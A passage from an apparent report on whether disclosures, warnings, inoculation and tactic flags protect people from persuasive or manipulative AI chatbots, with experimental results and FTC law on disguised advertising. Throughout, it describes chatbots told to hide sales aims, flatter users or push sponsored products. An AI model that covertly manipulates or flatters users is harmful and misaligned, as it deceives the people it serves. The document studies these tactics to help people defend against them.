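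Williams-Ceci mentions several possible reasons for the shift. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find that the suggested arguments come to mind more easily afterwards. The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations. In each case, knowing about the tool's bias might not help, because people now see the opinion as their own. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work if they appeared beside the suggestions as people wrote, which the experiments did not test.

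### Forewarning and inoculation

Psychologists were studying such warnings decades before chatbots existed. A forewarning tells people that somebody is about to try to persuade them, and may add the topic and the side. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, describe an earlier meta-analysis by Benoit (1998), which combined 12 experiments and found that forewarned people were less persuaded, with an average correlation of *r* = 0.18. With groups of equal size, this converts to a difference of

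*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²) ≈ 0.37 standard deviations.

If opinions follow a bell curve, the average forewarned person would be less persuaded than about 64% of people who had no warning. DISARM's effect was 0.50 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research but not extremely large.

Wood and Quinn's two meta-analyses found that people who were warned of a persuasive message resisted it once it arrived. They resisted even beforehand if the topic mattered to them and concerned immediate outcomes. On topics that mattered less to them, the warning moved people towards the persuader's position before they had heard any argument. Wood and Quinn suggest that agreeing early lets people avoid feeling gullible later. In some of the experiments they discuss, opinions moved back when the researchers cancelled the message.

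The two main explanations for why people resist persuasion after a warning are that the warning prompts them to think of counterarguments, or that they resent an attempt to limit their freedom and reject the message whatever it contains. The UK experiment in which disclosing a chatbot's intent halved its persuasive effect fits the counterargument explanation better.

Nearly all of this research has an important limit when applied to AI assistants. In the experiments that Wood and Quinn combined, researchers warned people about messages that opposed their views. A flattering chatbot supports the user's views, so the habit of defending one's opinion would not protect the user and might even help the chatbot persuade them.

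Inoculation goes further than forewarning by giving people a weakened example of an argument or tactic and practice in answering it. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist William McGuire, who compared it to a vaccine in 1961. A person first realises that her opinion is open to attack, then rehearses a defence. By this definition, the notice that Amazeen and Muddiman called inoculation against native ads was closer to a forewarning.

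The main meta-analysis, by Banas and Rains (2010), found that inoculation had pooled effects of roughly 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations, as Smith and colleagues report. Inoculation also protected people against arguments that the training had not covered. Protection faded after about two weeks. Making people feel more threatened did not significantly increase protection, which fits poorly with McGuire's account.

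More recent projects teach people to recognise persuasive techniques rather than to defend a particular opinion. Komissarov describes a field experiment in which researchers showed 90-second videos about tactics such as scapegoating to about 5.4 million YouTube users. Viewers became better at identifying manipulative content, which is evidence of recognition but not of resistance. Komissarov argues that people learning to use AI need a similar experience, because a student who has been fooled by a chatbot will be more careful than one who has only heard that chatbots make mistakes. He bases this on his own teaching and acknowledges that nobody had yet tested inoculation with AI.

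### Training people by having them play the model

In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (April 2026), Fan, Ge and colleagues reported on LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. They first predict the next word in a text, then imitate model answers, then choose which of two acceptable answers would earn a higher reward. Their score changes after every choice. They also produce persuasive messages about losing weight and see how models use emotional appeals and personal details. This part resembles inoculation, but most of the tutorial is about how models work.

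Of the 274 participants, 141 did the tutorial and 133 watched a video on the history of AI. Each then used one of three chatbots running on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money without naming a cause, and one helped book a hotel while promoting certain "Featured" ones.

The tutorial reduced the odds of giving in by 42%, with an interval from 4% to 65%. The share of people giving in would fall by a smaller percentage. Among people who watched the video and met the chatbot with no cause, 32.4% agreed to pay it, and a 42% cut in those odds would bring the share down to about 22%. Participants knew the payments were imaginary.

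It is unclear why LLMimic worked. People who did the tutorial rated their own AI literacy higher, but neither literacy nor trust in AI explained who was persuaded. The video was also an imperfect comparison because it was passive and did not give people the same practice with persuasion. Fan and colleagues did not test whether the effect lasted beyond the session.

LLMimic also seems to have reduced donations to a real charity, so it may make people resist good requests as well as bad ones. Fan and colleagues see some signs of better judgment. Among those who agreed to pay, people who had done the tutorial offered more to the charity than the others ($72 compared with $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 compared with $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, so the groups are no longer comparable.

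### Why some warnings worked

These four kinds of help differ in several ways at once.

| Help | Timing | What people learned | Where the influence lay | Effect on influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISARM | During the chat, reply by reply | The tactic and the hidden aim | In phrases that software could highlight | 78% less shift |
| Warnings about flattery | On screen throughout | The chatbot's general tendency | In agreement across the whole chat | No reliable reduction |
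| Warnings to writers | Before or after writing | The tool's bias | In the pattern of suggestions | No reduction found |
| LLMimic | Before meeting the chatbot | How models learn and persuade | In requests, or in the hotels promoted | 42% lower odds of giving in |

Timing alone does not explain why some interventions worked and others failed. Intent disclosures and LLMimic worked even though people saw them beforehand, and the warnings about flattery failed despite staying on screen throughout. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested timing directly by warning some writers beforehand and telling others afterward, and neither worked. Benoit likewise found that a delay between warning and message made no difference.

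Learning about a tactic before making up one's mind may still matter. The participants without DISARM learned of the chatbot's hidden aim at the end of the study, and their willingness to act on its advice fell from 4.2 to 3.6. That was higher than the 3.2 that DISARM users reported before they were told of the aim. However, DISARM users had also received more information, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing.

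There is less evidence on whether more specific warnings work better. The most detailed warning about flattery did no better than the shorter one, and in Orchinik and Rand's experiment, telling people which side the chatbot was on had no detectable extra effect. But all of those messages described the chatbot as a whole. Nobody has yet compared a general warning with flags on particular replies in the same chat. Smith and colleagues could do this by giving one group only DISARM's opening notice.

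The most plausible explanation seems to be whether people can see the tactic in the text, because a highlighted sentence is easier to argue with than a pattern of agreement or a series of half-finished phrases. This would also fit the weak effect of the "Sponsored" label in the bookshop. No experiment has tested it by varying visibility alone.

Another explanation that fits equally well is that DISARM users could reject the chatbot's advice and keep their original opinion, whereas people who rejected the flattery had to consider that they might have behaved badly. To test which explanation is right, researchers could flag each flattering reply as it appeared, with a note such as "This reply takes your side, as it would have whatever you had done." If people were just as sure they were right with the note as without it, making the tactic visible would not be enough to counter it.

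## Testing whether a disclosure works and whether it does harm

A shop that plans to show the notice "This assistant has instructions to sell you a Norvane" can test it on volunteers first. The shop should measure what they buy and which advice they follow, as well as whether they trust the assistant less. They might distrust it and buy the Norvane anyway, or become just as wary of its good advice.

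### A test with four groups

The shop has to decide what would count as success. It could check whether people saw the notice, whether they understood that the answer was a pitch, whether the pitch persuaded them less, or whether they chose a laptop that suited them. A notice can do well on one measure and badly on another. DISARM lowered people's trust in the chatbot's intentions by 0.84 standard deviations but their willingness to act on its advice by only 0.52, and it had no clear effect on their confidence in their own opinions. Smith and colleagues argue that awareness alone should not count as success, and they would also check whether users get the chatbot to stop manipulating them or leave the conversation.

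Making a better decision matters most to the student, but researchers can measure this only if they know which choice is better. The shop could ask every participant to imagine that they are usually near a socket and want to spend as little as possible, which makes the Calder the right choice. A random half would get a fair answer recommending the Calder, and the rest would get the pitch for the Norvane. In each group, a random half would also see the notice.

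People who get the fair answer without the notice show how many would buy the Norvane when nobody pushes it. Without this group, the shop could not tell how much persuasion the notice had to remove. People who get the fair answer with the notice show how it affects their response to good advice. The shop needs to know this because the notice would appear above everything the assistant writes, including answers that the sales instruction did not affect.

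Before collecting data, the shop should also write down the smallest effect that would make the notice worth having. This determines how many people the test needs, and stops the shop from calling whatever result it gets a success.

### Good advice and bad advice

A disclosure that lowers trust in good and bad advice alike does not help people tell them apart. A disclosure's selectivity is the fall in the number of people who follow bad advice, minus the fall in the number who follow good advice. The table below gives invented results for a general warning that AI assistants can be biased, and for flags that appear on suspicious replies and occasionally on an honest one.

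| | Follow the pitch (of 100) | Follow the fair answer (of 100) | Right laptop if half of all answers are pitches | Right laptop if one in ten is a pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 60 | 80 | 60% | 76% |
| General warning | 40 | 60 | 60% | 60% |
| Flags | 40 | 78 | 69% | 76% |

Both notices reduce the number who follow the pitch from 60 to 40, so a test that used only pitches would rate them equally. But selectivity is 0 (20 − 20) for the general warning and 18 (20 − 2) for the flags. With the general warning, 60% of people buy the Calder whichever answer they get, so the assistant's advice no longer makes a difference.

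The last column shows that even a selective notice may not be worth much if most answers are honest. Let *p* be the share of answers that are pitches, *g* the fall in people following a pitch, and *h* the fall in people following a fair answer. The notice leads to more good choices only if

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *h*.

The general warning therefore helps only if more than half of all answers are pitches, while the flags help if more than one in eleven are.

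Nobody can yet fill in such a table for the disclosures in the earlier experiments, because the bookshop, UK campaign chatbot and DISARM experiments all lacked a group that saw the disclosure with honest advice. The DISARM results give a hint that wariness spreads. By the end of the study, participants in both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start. The belief that assistants have their users' interests at heart fell further among DISARM users, by 0.32 standard deviations. However, Smith and colleagues asked about this only after telling everyone that the chatbot had been manipulative.

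### The main results on one scale

Researchers report persuasion in different units, but dividing by the size of the original effect puts the results on one scale:

share removed = (effect without the disclosure − effect with it) / effect without the disclosure.

| Disclosure | Effect without it (points) | Removed (points) | Share removed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI label on a written message (Gallegos and colleagues) | 9.7 | −0.1 | −1% | −20% to 18% |
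| AI label on a chatbot (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*) | 12.6 | −0.1 | 0% | −20% to 19% |
| "Sponsored" label and warning (Salvi and colleagues) | 34.4 | 5.7 | 17% | −3% to 36% |
| Aim and instructions of a chatbot (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*) | 12.6 | 6.8 | 54% | 35% to 73% |
| Tactic flags (Smith and colleagues) | 15.3 | 12.0 | 78% | 52% to 106% |

A negative share means people who saw the disclosure moved slightly more, and a share above 100% means they moved away from the chatbot's position. The ranges are a little too narrow because they don't include the uncertainty in the original effect. The 54% comes from a difference that the researchers adjusted for people's starting opinions. The unadjusted averages of 12.6 and 6.3 give 50%.

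The experiments do not establish that flags work better than intent disclosures, or that intent disclosures work better than sponsorship labels, though this may be true. This is partly because they measured the original effect in different ways. Salvi and colleagues compared a persuasive chat with one that contained no persuasion. The other two chatbot experiments counted all movement between a person's first and second rating, including any drift that might have happened without persuasion. If 3 of the 12.6 points in the UK experiment were drift, the intent disclosure removed 6.8 of the remaining 9.6 points, or 71%. If 3.3 of DISARM's 15.3 points were drift, the flags removed all of the actual persuasion.

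The outcomes differed too. Bookshop customers picked a book they expected to receive. The others moved a slider, which makes it easier to hide that a chatbot has persuaded you. DISARM users also had good reason to resist, because the advice was harmful, whereas the sponsored book was as good a match as the rest.

The disclosures also differed in how realistic they were. Companies already use the word "Sponsored", but an honest campaign would have no concealment instruction to quote, and real software could not read its flags from the chatbot's plan. Some of the gap between 17% and 78% therefore probably reflects the difference between current practice and an ideal. To rank the disclosures properly, researchers would have to test them all on the same chatbot and the same choice.

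### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

The bookshop label's non-significant result is too imprecise to show that labels don't work. The estimated fall was 5.7 points with a standard error of about 3.5, so the 95% interval runs from a fall of 12.6 points to a rise of 1.1. The label could have removed anything from none to about 36% of the 34.4-point effect, and many regulators would welcome a reduction of a third. With the wider interval that corrects for the number of comparisons, the upper end is 44%.

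The experiment was too small to settle the matter. Salvi and colleagues had planned for about 400 people per condition, enough to detect a difference of 10 points. If the label's true effect were 5.7 points, a study of that size would find it significant less than 40% of the time. For an 80% chance, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

7.84 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²,

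where *a* and *b* are the shares choosing the sponsored product without and with the label. With 0.612 and 0.555, this comes to about 1,170 people per group, almost three times as many as took part.

Researchers who want to show that an effect is negligible need an equivalence test, like the one on the AI label in the UK experiment. They first choose a margin, the largest effect they would ignore. They then test separately for each direction whether the data rule out an effect that large. If both tests succeed, the true effect probably lies between the two limits. With the usual 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits entirely inside the margin.

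Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose their margin of 3.7 points before collecting data. The 90% interval for the label's effect ran from 1.97 points less persuasion to 2.08 points more, which is within that margin. Its effects on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot and how manipulative they thought it was were also negligible by similar tests. This is much better evidence of a negligible effect than a result that fails to reach significance.

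How much a pass means depends on the margin, though. A label that removed 3.7 of 12.6 points would have removed 29% of the persuasion, which some people would not call negligible. The interval is more informative here than the pass, because it suggests that the label removed at most about 16% of the persuasion.

The bookshop label would fail an equivalence test even with a generous margin of 10 points, because its 90% interval runs from a fall of 11.4 points to roughly zero. The data therefore don't show whether the label works. The evidence on the AI label for written messages is clearer. Gallegos and colleagues did not run an equivalence test, but their 90% interval would have been about −1.4 to 1.7 points, well within the 3-point difference they designed their study to detect.

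### Advisers who exaggerate after a disclosure

A disclosure can also change what the adviser says. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment on this, in which 147 students played advisers or estimators. The estimators guessed the value of jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. Their advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value. The estimators saw it for about ten seconds from a metre away, so they had reason to rely on the advice.

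Estimators guessed the value of jars worth $18.16 after receiving advice. Some advisers earned more if the estimator guessed accurately, and others earned more if the estimator guessed too high. The researchers disclosed this conflict of interest to some estimators in large bold type beneath the advice. Cain's dissertation gives the averages.

| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Advice minus the adviser's own private estimate |
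|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | Within $1 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosure more than doubled advisers' exaggeration. Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect the warning to make people discount it. They may also feel less guilty about misleading somebody who "has been warned".

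Sah (2019) repeated the main experiment from a later paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), and again found that disclosure made advice more biased. But she found little or no effect on recipients' estimates, which were not clearly higher or less accurate. The evidence that disclosure makes advice worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms the people who receive the advice.

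Real advisers also have more to lose than students who give anonymous advice. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) accept that experimental results conflict and that feedback, penalties and professional norms might reduce the harm. But they doubt the encouraging results, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. That objection also applies to the UK card and to DISARM, which left people in little doubt that the chatbot was working against them.

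People can know about a conflict of interest without knowing how far to correct for it. Cain describes an unpublished experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone trying to get them to answer too high, and others read that it was random. Students' answers shifted towards the suggestions, and no version of the disclosure made a significant difference. But with two kinds of suggestion and four disclosures, there were only about 14 students per combination, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

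Disclosure can also add social pressure. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah describe a "burden of disclosure", in which people trust the advice less but feel more obliged to follow it. A patient who learns that her doctor is paid to enroll her in a trial may worry that refusing would look like an accusation. People probably feel less of this pressure with a chatbot, but researchers should test this.

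It is less clear whether AI assistants would exaggerate. In the bookshop experiment, Salvi and colleagues estimated that the models' small changes in tactics under the label altered the share of people choosing sponsored books by only 0.6 percentage points. But the researchers wrote the sales instruction and kept it fixed, whereas a real shop that loses sales because of a notice can tell its assistant to push harder. Anyone evaluating a disclosure rule should therefore compare assistants' answers again some months after it takes effect.

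Shops might also respond in ways that experiments with fixed instructions cannot reveal. Cain warns that a duty to disclose gives advisers a reason to avoid the conditions that trigger it. A shop might drop its sales instruction, which would help customers. Or it might use a model trained to favor the products it sells, which would leave no instruction to disclose.

### What people infer from a missing label

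When some items carry a warning, people find the items without one more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises earlier research on this "implied truth effect" and notes that it persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. If an assistant labels its paid recommendations, the student may assume every unlabelled answer is neutral, including one that flatters her or follows a shop's sales instruction.

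Some extra trust in unlabelled answers is reasonable. Suppose 20 of every 100 answers are slanted and labels catch half of them. Of the 90 unlabelled answers, 10 are slanted, or 11%, so an unlabelled answer is safer than an average one. If labels catch only 2 of the 20, 18 of the remaining 98 are slanted, or 18%, so an unlabelled answer is only slightly safer than average. The harm comes when people trust unlabelled answers more than the labels' coverage justifies. Clearer wording could reduce this harm, for example by stating that the label covers only paid placements, but the finding that explanations did not remove the effect is discouraging.

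To detect this harm, a researcher needs a control group that sees no labels. A researcher who only compares labelled and unlabelled answers in the same chat cannot tell whether the labels lowered trust in the labelled answers or raised trust in the others.

### AI labels on true and false posts

Lin and Zhang reported a more direct failure in *Visible sources and invisible risks* (*Journal of Science Communication*, 2026). They asked 433 people in China to rate eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. Each post was randomly assigned to appear with or without a red notice saying its content had been "detected as being generated by AI".

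The label lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised that of false ones. Lin and Zhang had expected it to lower belief in the false posts and preserve or raise belief in the true ones. They suggest that readers think of machines as objective, which helps a claim that sounds factual, but also as cold, which hurts a careful explanation. True posts lost more credibility among people with a negative view of AI.

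A simpler explanation is that the label merely made people less sure of their judgment, so they moved both ratings towards the middle of the scale. This would produce the same pattern because Lin and Zhang had selected true posts that test readers found credible (above 3.5) and false ones that they found doubtful (1.5 to 2.5). Researchers could test this by adding truths that sound implausible and falsehoods that sound plausible. If uncertainty is the cause, the label should raise belief in the implausible truths and lower it in the plausible falsehoods.

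Other experiments have not found this reversal. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate to a representative sample of UK adults. Some of the earlier studies reviewed in that paper and in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found no significant effect on credibility. Lin and Zhang also point out that people in China tend to view AI more favourably than people in the West, so the reversal may not occur elsewhere. Still, an AI label doesn't indicate whether a post is true, so there was little reason to expect it to help readers tell true posts from false ones.

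### Disclosing early or getting caught

In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Long, Oyewole and colleagues, 2025), 1,500 US adults saw four real social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), on subjects such as strep throat and hearing loss. Some posts carried a notice that AI had generated or edited them, some carried a notice that AI had not been used, and some did not mention AI. One group saw all four posts without a notice, then read that, according to news reports, the CDC had used AI for such messages and chosen not to disclose it.

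The early notice lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 on a seven-point scale, and "edited by AI" lowered it no less than "generated by AI". Long and colleagues also report that people who saw the notice retained 17% less information, but they appear to have misread their own model. The coefficient of −0.19 means the notice multiplied the odds of a correct answer by *e*^−0.19 ≈ 0.83, a 17% fall in the odds. Participants answered about 79% of the questions correctly on average. Cutting the odds by 17% from there gives about 76%, a loss of roughly a quarter of a question out of eight.

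The loss is small but may be real. A badge denying AI use did not have the same effect, so the loss probably didn't come from a badge distracting people. They may have read a post less carefully once they believed AI had made it. That would be a real drawback for a health agency, since the posts were accurate and, as far as the researchers knew, made without AI. If AI had written them and made mistakes, some extra caution would have been useful.

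Trust in the CDC fell by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale among people who learned about the AI afterwards, and by only 0.01 among those who knew from the start. But the message the first group read afterwards described a news exposé and a decision to hide the facts, so the larger drop reflects the apparent concealment as well as the timing. An agency that corrected the record itself might lose less trust.

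An operator that cares only about the next sale could take these results as a reason not to disclose, because participants rarely suspected AI when nobody mentioned it. Its choice then depends on how likely it is to get caught. Customers would probably resent a hidden sales instruction more than undisclosed AI help with a health poster, but few could discover the instruction without a leak, an audit or an investigation.

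## How the FTC has treated disguised persuasion

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency most likely to investigate a hidden sales instruction. Since the 1960s it has applied much the same test to disguised advertising in newspaper columns, television programmes, search results and YouTube videos. An assistant that concealed a payment from Norvane's maker would probably fail that test. But the FTC might never hear about it, and in four of its leading cases on hidden endorsements the companies paid no fine.

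### The legal test

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce but does not define deception. The FTC (1983) explained how it understands the word in a letter to Congress, now known as its deception statement. A practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- It involves a statement, an omission or other conduct that is likely to mislead consumers.
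- It would mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do about a product.

The FTC does not have to prove that a practice actually misled anyone. It considers only reasonable readings, so companies are protected from far-fetched ones. For example, a baker can sell "Danish pastry" made in America even if a few people think it comes from Denmark. But a reasonable reading need not be the most common one, and a practice that misleads "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers is deceptive. If the company intended a particular reading, the FTC presumes that reading is reasonable.

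The FTC decides what a message conveys by its net impression, the overall effect of the words, pictures and layout. The deception statement quotes an earlier description of this as judging "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". An advertiser therefore cannot defend a misleading headline by pointing to accurate small print, because many reasonable people read only the headline. A message can also be deceptive even if every sentence in it is true, which matters for the Norvane pitch.

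Omissions are harder to judge. A company has to disclose a fact if leaving it out would make its other statements misleading or leave a customer with a reasonable but false expectation, but it does not have to mention every fact that would help the customer.

The term "material connection" comes up in nearly every case about recommendations. It means a tie between an endorser and a seller that could affect how much weight people give the endorsement, such as a payment, a free product or a share in the business. The endorser must disclose the connection if the audience would not reasonably expect it. A television commercial, for example, doesn't need to disclose that the advertiser paid the actor, because people already assume it.

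The disclosure must also be "clear and conspicuous". In 2002, FTC staff listed four things to consider: how prominent the notice is, where it appears, how close it is to the claim it qualifies, and whether people can easily understand it.

### Advertisements that look like something else

The FTC first addressed advertisements in the style of news in 1967 and 1968, according to its *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016). An advertising column in a newspaper described local restaurants as a reporter would, with details such as the chef's name, how he prepared a dish and whether guests could dance. The FTC decided that printing the price of a meal did not stop the column from reading like news, and suggested putting the word "ADVERTISEMENT" in clear type close to it. The FTC also warned that an advertisement might copy a news article so exactly that the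 word could not cure the deception.

Later advertisers copied other formats. In a 1996 case, a bookseller had mailed people an ad that looked like a book review torn from a magazine. It had a ragged left edge, page numbers and part of an unrelated article on the back. A sticky note addressed the recipient by first name and added, "Try this. It works! J."

Programme-length commercials, or infomercials, spread in the 1980s after broadcasting regulators dropped a ban on them. The FTC brought its first case against one in 1989. The programme, *Consumer Challenge*, was billed as investigative reporting on whether a brand of sunglasses was an innovation or a "rip-off", but the sunglasses' seller was behind it. In nearly all its later infomercial cases, the FTC required the words "PAID ADVERTISEMENT" to appear at the start and again whenever the programme told viewers how to order, so viewers who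 tuned in late would still see the notice before buying.

The FTC has held since at least 1976 that a disclosure can come too late. That year, it found that people selling the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had gained entry to homes by posing as researchers or as couriers with a prize. It ordered them to show a card stating the purpose of the visit before they went in, since a customer who learns the truth from the order form has already sat through the sales pitch. The FTC calls such tricks "misleading door openers" and regards them as potentially unlawful even if the customer learns the truth before paying. Congress took the same view when it required telemarketers to say promptly that they were selling something, and when it banned false sender and subject lines in commercial email.

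### Paid search results

Search engines were the first machines to answer people's questions with results that somebody might have paid for. In 2001 a campaign group, Commercial Alert, complained that seven companies were mixing advertisements into their results. The FTC (2002) staff replied that search engines had always ranked pages by relevance, so people could reasonably expect them to keep doing so, and an engine that sold higher positions might need to tell them. The staff wrote that the purpose of a label was to let people know when they were "being solicited, as opposed to being impartially informed", a distinction close to the one between advocacy and a report.

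The seven companies ran 12 search sites, 11 of which already separated paid rankings from other results. The staff objected mainly to the labels. They considered "Sponsored Links" a step in the right direction, but some sites used "Spotlight", "Resources" or "Featured Listings", or no label at all. In paid inclusion, a company pays to enter the list of pages that an engine can show. The staff wanted sites to explain this practice if it affected rankings. They took no action against the seven companies, but asked the search industry to improve its disclosures.

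FTC staff wrote to search engines again in 2013 because paid results had become harder to recognise. The letters went to seven general search engines, including Google and Bing, and to 17 specialised ones for shopping, travel and local businesses. They mentioned voice assistants on phones, and the FTC stressed that the advice would apply whatever form search took in future. A staff letter does not bind the Commission that runs the agency, but in 2015 the Commission adopted the staff's reasoning about search results.

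### The 2015 statement, the guides and the rule

The Commission did so in its policy statement on deceptively formatted advertisements, announced in December 2015 as native advertising was spreading through news sites. The statement draws on the cases above and makes explicit that a format can be deceptive by itself. An advertisement that looks like independent journalism can break the law "even if the product claims communicated are truthful", because it can mislead readers about who is speaking. When the FTC announced the statement, it explained that knowing something is an ad affects how much people believe it and whether they open it.

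People therefore need the disclosure before they engage. If a paid article appears among news headlines, a label on the article itself is too late, because the reader has already clicked on what she took for news. Under the statement, a label is adequate only if reasonable consumers recognise the advertisement as advertising. In a guide for businesses published at the same time, FTC staff recommended words such as "Ad" and "Paid Advertisement" and advised against "Promoted".

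Some advertising needs no disclosure. A picture of a sports car with an invitation to come and drive it is plainly an advertisement, wherever it appears. Paid product placement in a film usually needs no notice if the film makes no factual claim about the product, because there is no claim for viewers to believe too readily. This exception might cover an assistant that wrote a short story whose heroine opens a Norvane, but it would not cover one that recommends the Norvane for its battery.

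The Endorsement Guides apply the deception test to recommendations. The FTC extended them to blogs and social media in 2009 and revised them in 2023. Under the 2023 version, a disclosure is clear and conspicuous if ordinary people would find it difficult to miss and easy to understand, and online it should be unavoidable. The revised guides also cover endorsers that only appear to be people, such as computer-generated influencers. It is less clear whether an assistant that speaks as an assistant is an endorser or its recommendation is simply a statement by the company that runs it, though the deception test would apply in either case.

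Guides and policy statements describe how the FTC interprets the law, whereas a rule creates duties that the FTC can enforce with fines. In 2024 the FTC adopted a rule against fake reviews and testimonials, including AI-written reviews attributed to customers who do not exist. It has since warned ten companies about possible violations. A shop's AI assistant that made up a quotation from a delighted student might come under this rule, but one that only left out the Calder would not.

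### Four cases about paid endorsements

Between 2015 and 2017, the FTC settled four cases about online influencers who promoted products without properly disclosing their ties to the seller. The companies settled before any court ruled, so the details below are the FTC's allegations.

| Case | What the promoters received | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Machinima (2015) | $15,000 and $30,000 for two of them; up to $25,000 each for a larger group | 980,000 views for the first two |
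| Lord & Taylor (2016) | $1,000 to $4,000 each and a free dress | 11.4 million Instagram users |
| Warner Bros. (2016) | Hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars each and a free game | More than 5.5 million views |
| CSGO Lotto (2017) | $2,500 to $55,000 each | More than 5.7 million views for one owner's videos alone |

Machinima, an online entertainment network, paid YouTube creators to praise Microsoft's Xbox One console and its games. It had guaranteed Microsoft's advertising agency, Starcom, at least 19 million views. According to Tubefilter's *Machinima Settles FTC Charges Of Deceptive Xbox Products Promotion With YouTube Influencers* (2015), creators had to keep the deal secret to be paid. The FTC's order instead barred Machinima from paying anyone who had not made the required disclosure. It also required Machinima to check within 90 days of a campaign's start that the disclosures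 were still in place.

FTC staff also considered Microsoft and Starcom responsible for the missing disclosures, but closed the investigation of both because the companies had policies meant to prevent such lapses, the lapses seemed isolated, and both had quickly made Machinima fix the problem. An advertiser that pays for placement in another company's AI assistant could therefore be responsible for missing disclosures too, and would be wise to check that the assistant includes them.

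The department store chain Lord & Taylor paid 50 fashion influencers to post pictures of themselves in the same paisley dress over one weekend. It approved each post in advance and required the influencers to tag the store and use the collection's name. The posts identified the store but did not disclose that it had paid for them. The store had also paid for and edited an article in the online magazine *Nylon* that looked like ordinary journalism. The dress quickly sold out, though this does not show how many buyers would have acted differently if they had known about the payments. The FTC ordered Lord & Taylor to disclose such ties, to stop presenting paid material as independent, and to monitor its campaigns. It must also have influencers sign a statement acknowledging their duty to disclose, as AdExchanger's *No #Ad, No Dice* reports.

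The Warner Bros. case is the most useful one for designers because the company did ask for disclosures. It hired YouTube creators to promote the video game *Middle Earth: Shadow of Mordor* and told them to be positive and not to reveal bugs. It had them put the sponsorship notice in the description box under the video, along with other text it required. In most cases this meant viewers saw the notice only if they clicked "Show More", and that button did not appear at all when the videos were posted on Facebook or Twitter. Some creators mentioned getting the game early but not being paid. One creator, PewDiePie, accounted for about two-thirds of the views. The FTC ordered Warner Bros. to make disclosures clear and conspicuous, teach influencers about them, monitor the videos and, in some circumstances, withhold payment from creators who did not comply.

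CSGO Lotto was a website where people gambled with virtual items from the game *Counter-Strike*, which they could trade for real money. Trevor Martin and Thomas Cassell posted videos of themselves winning on the site, with titles such as "HOW TO WIN $13,000 IN 5 MINUTES", without adequately disclosing that they owned it. They also paid other influencers to promote the site and prohibited them from criticising it. The FTC ordered the two men and their company to disclose such connections and to stop presenting endorsers as ordinary users. When it made the order final, the FTC (2017) described the case as its first against individual influencers. The case is relevant to companies whose assistants favour their own products because it shows that a hidden connection can be ownership as well as payment.

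None of the four companies paid a fine. The settlement terms that the FTC announced for Machinima include no payment, and trade and legal reports say the other three paid no fine either (AdExchanger on Lord & Taylor, Broadcasting & Cable's *Warner Bros. Settles FTC Game Promotion Complaint* on Warner Bros., and Manatt's *FTC Settles Social Media Influencer Investigation With CSGO Lotto* on CSGO Lotto). CSGO Lotto accepted ten years of FTC oversight instead of a fine.

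This outcome was typical, because Section 5 itself provides no fine for a first violation. A company that breaks a final order, however, can face a fine for each violation. The maximum was $16,000 at the time of the Lord & Taylor settlement and $40,654 by September 2017. If Lord & Taylor had repeated its campaign under the order, and each of the 50 posts had counted as a violation, it would have risked $800,000 in fines at the $16,000 maximum. The first campaign cost it at most $200,000 in influencers' fees, plus the dresses and whatever it spent on lawyers and publicity. The 2024 rule on fake reviews lets the FTC seek a fine the first time a company knowingly breaks it.

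### What FTC staff wrote about chatbots in 2023

Atleson, a lawyer in the FTC's advertising division, applied these principles to generative AI in *The Luring Test*, a 2023 post on the agency's business blog. He argued that companies could exploit "unearned human trust", because people tend to regard a machine's answers as impartial and to warm to a chatbot that calls itself "I". He wrote that people "should know if an AI product's response is steering them" towards a product, website or service because of a commercial relationship. He also wanted companies to separate paid from unpaid material in anything an AI generates.

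Atleson also raised unfairness as a second legal route. Even a practice that deceives nobody can be unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. He suggested that manipulation could be unfair or deceptive when it leads people to act against their own goals. Under this approach, disclosure might not be enough, because a chatbot that announced its aim and then talked a man in debt into a ruinous loan could still be acting unfairly.

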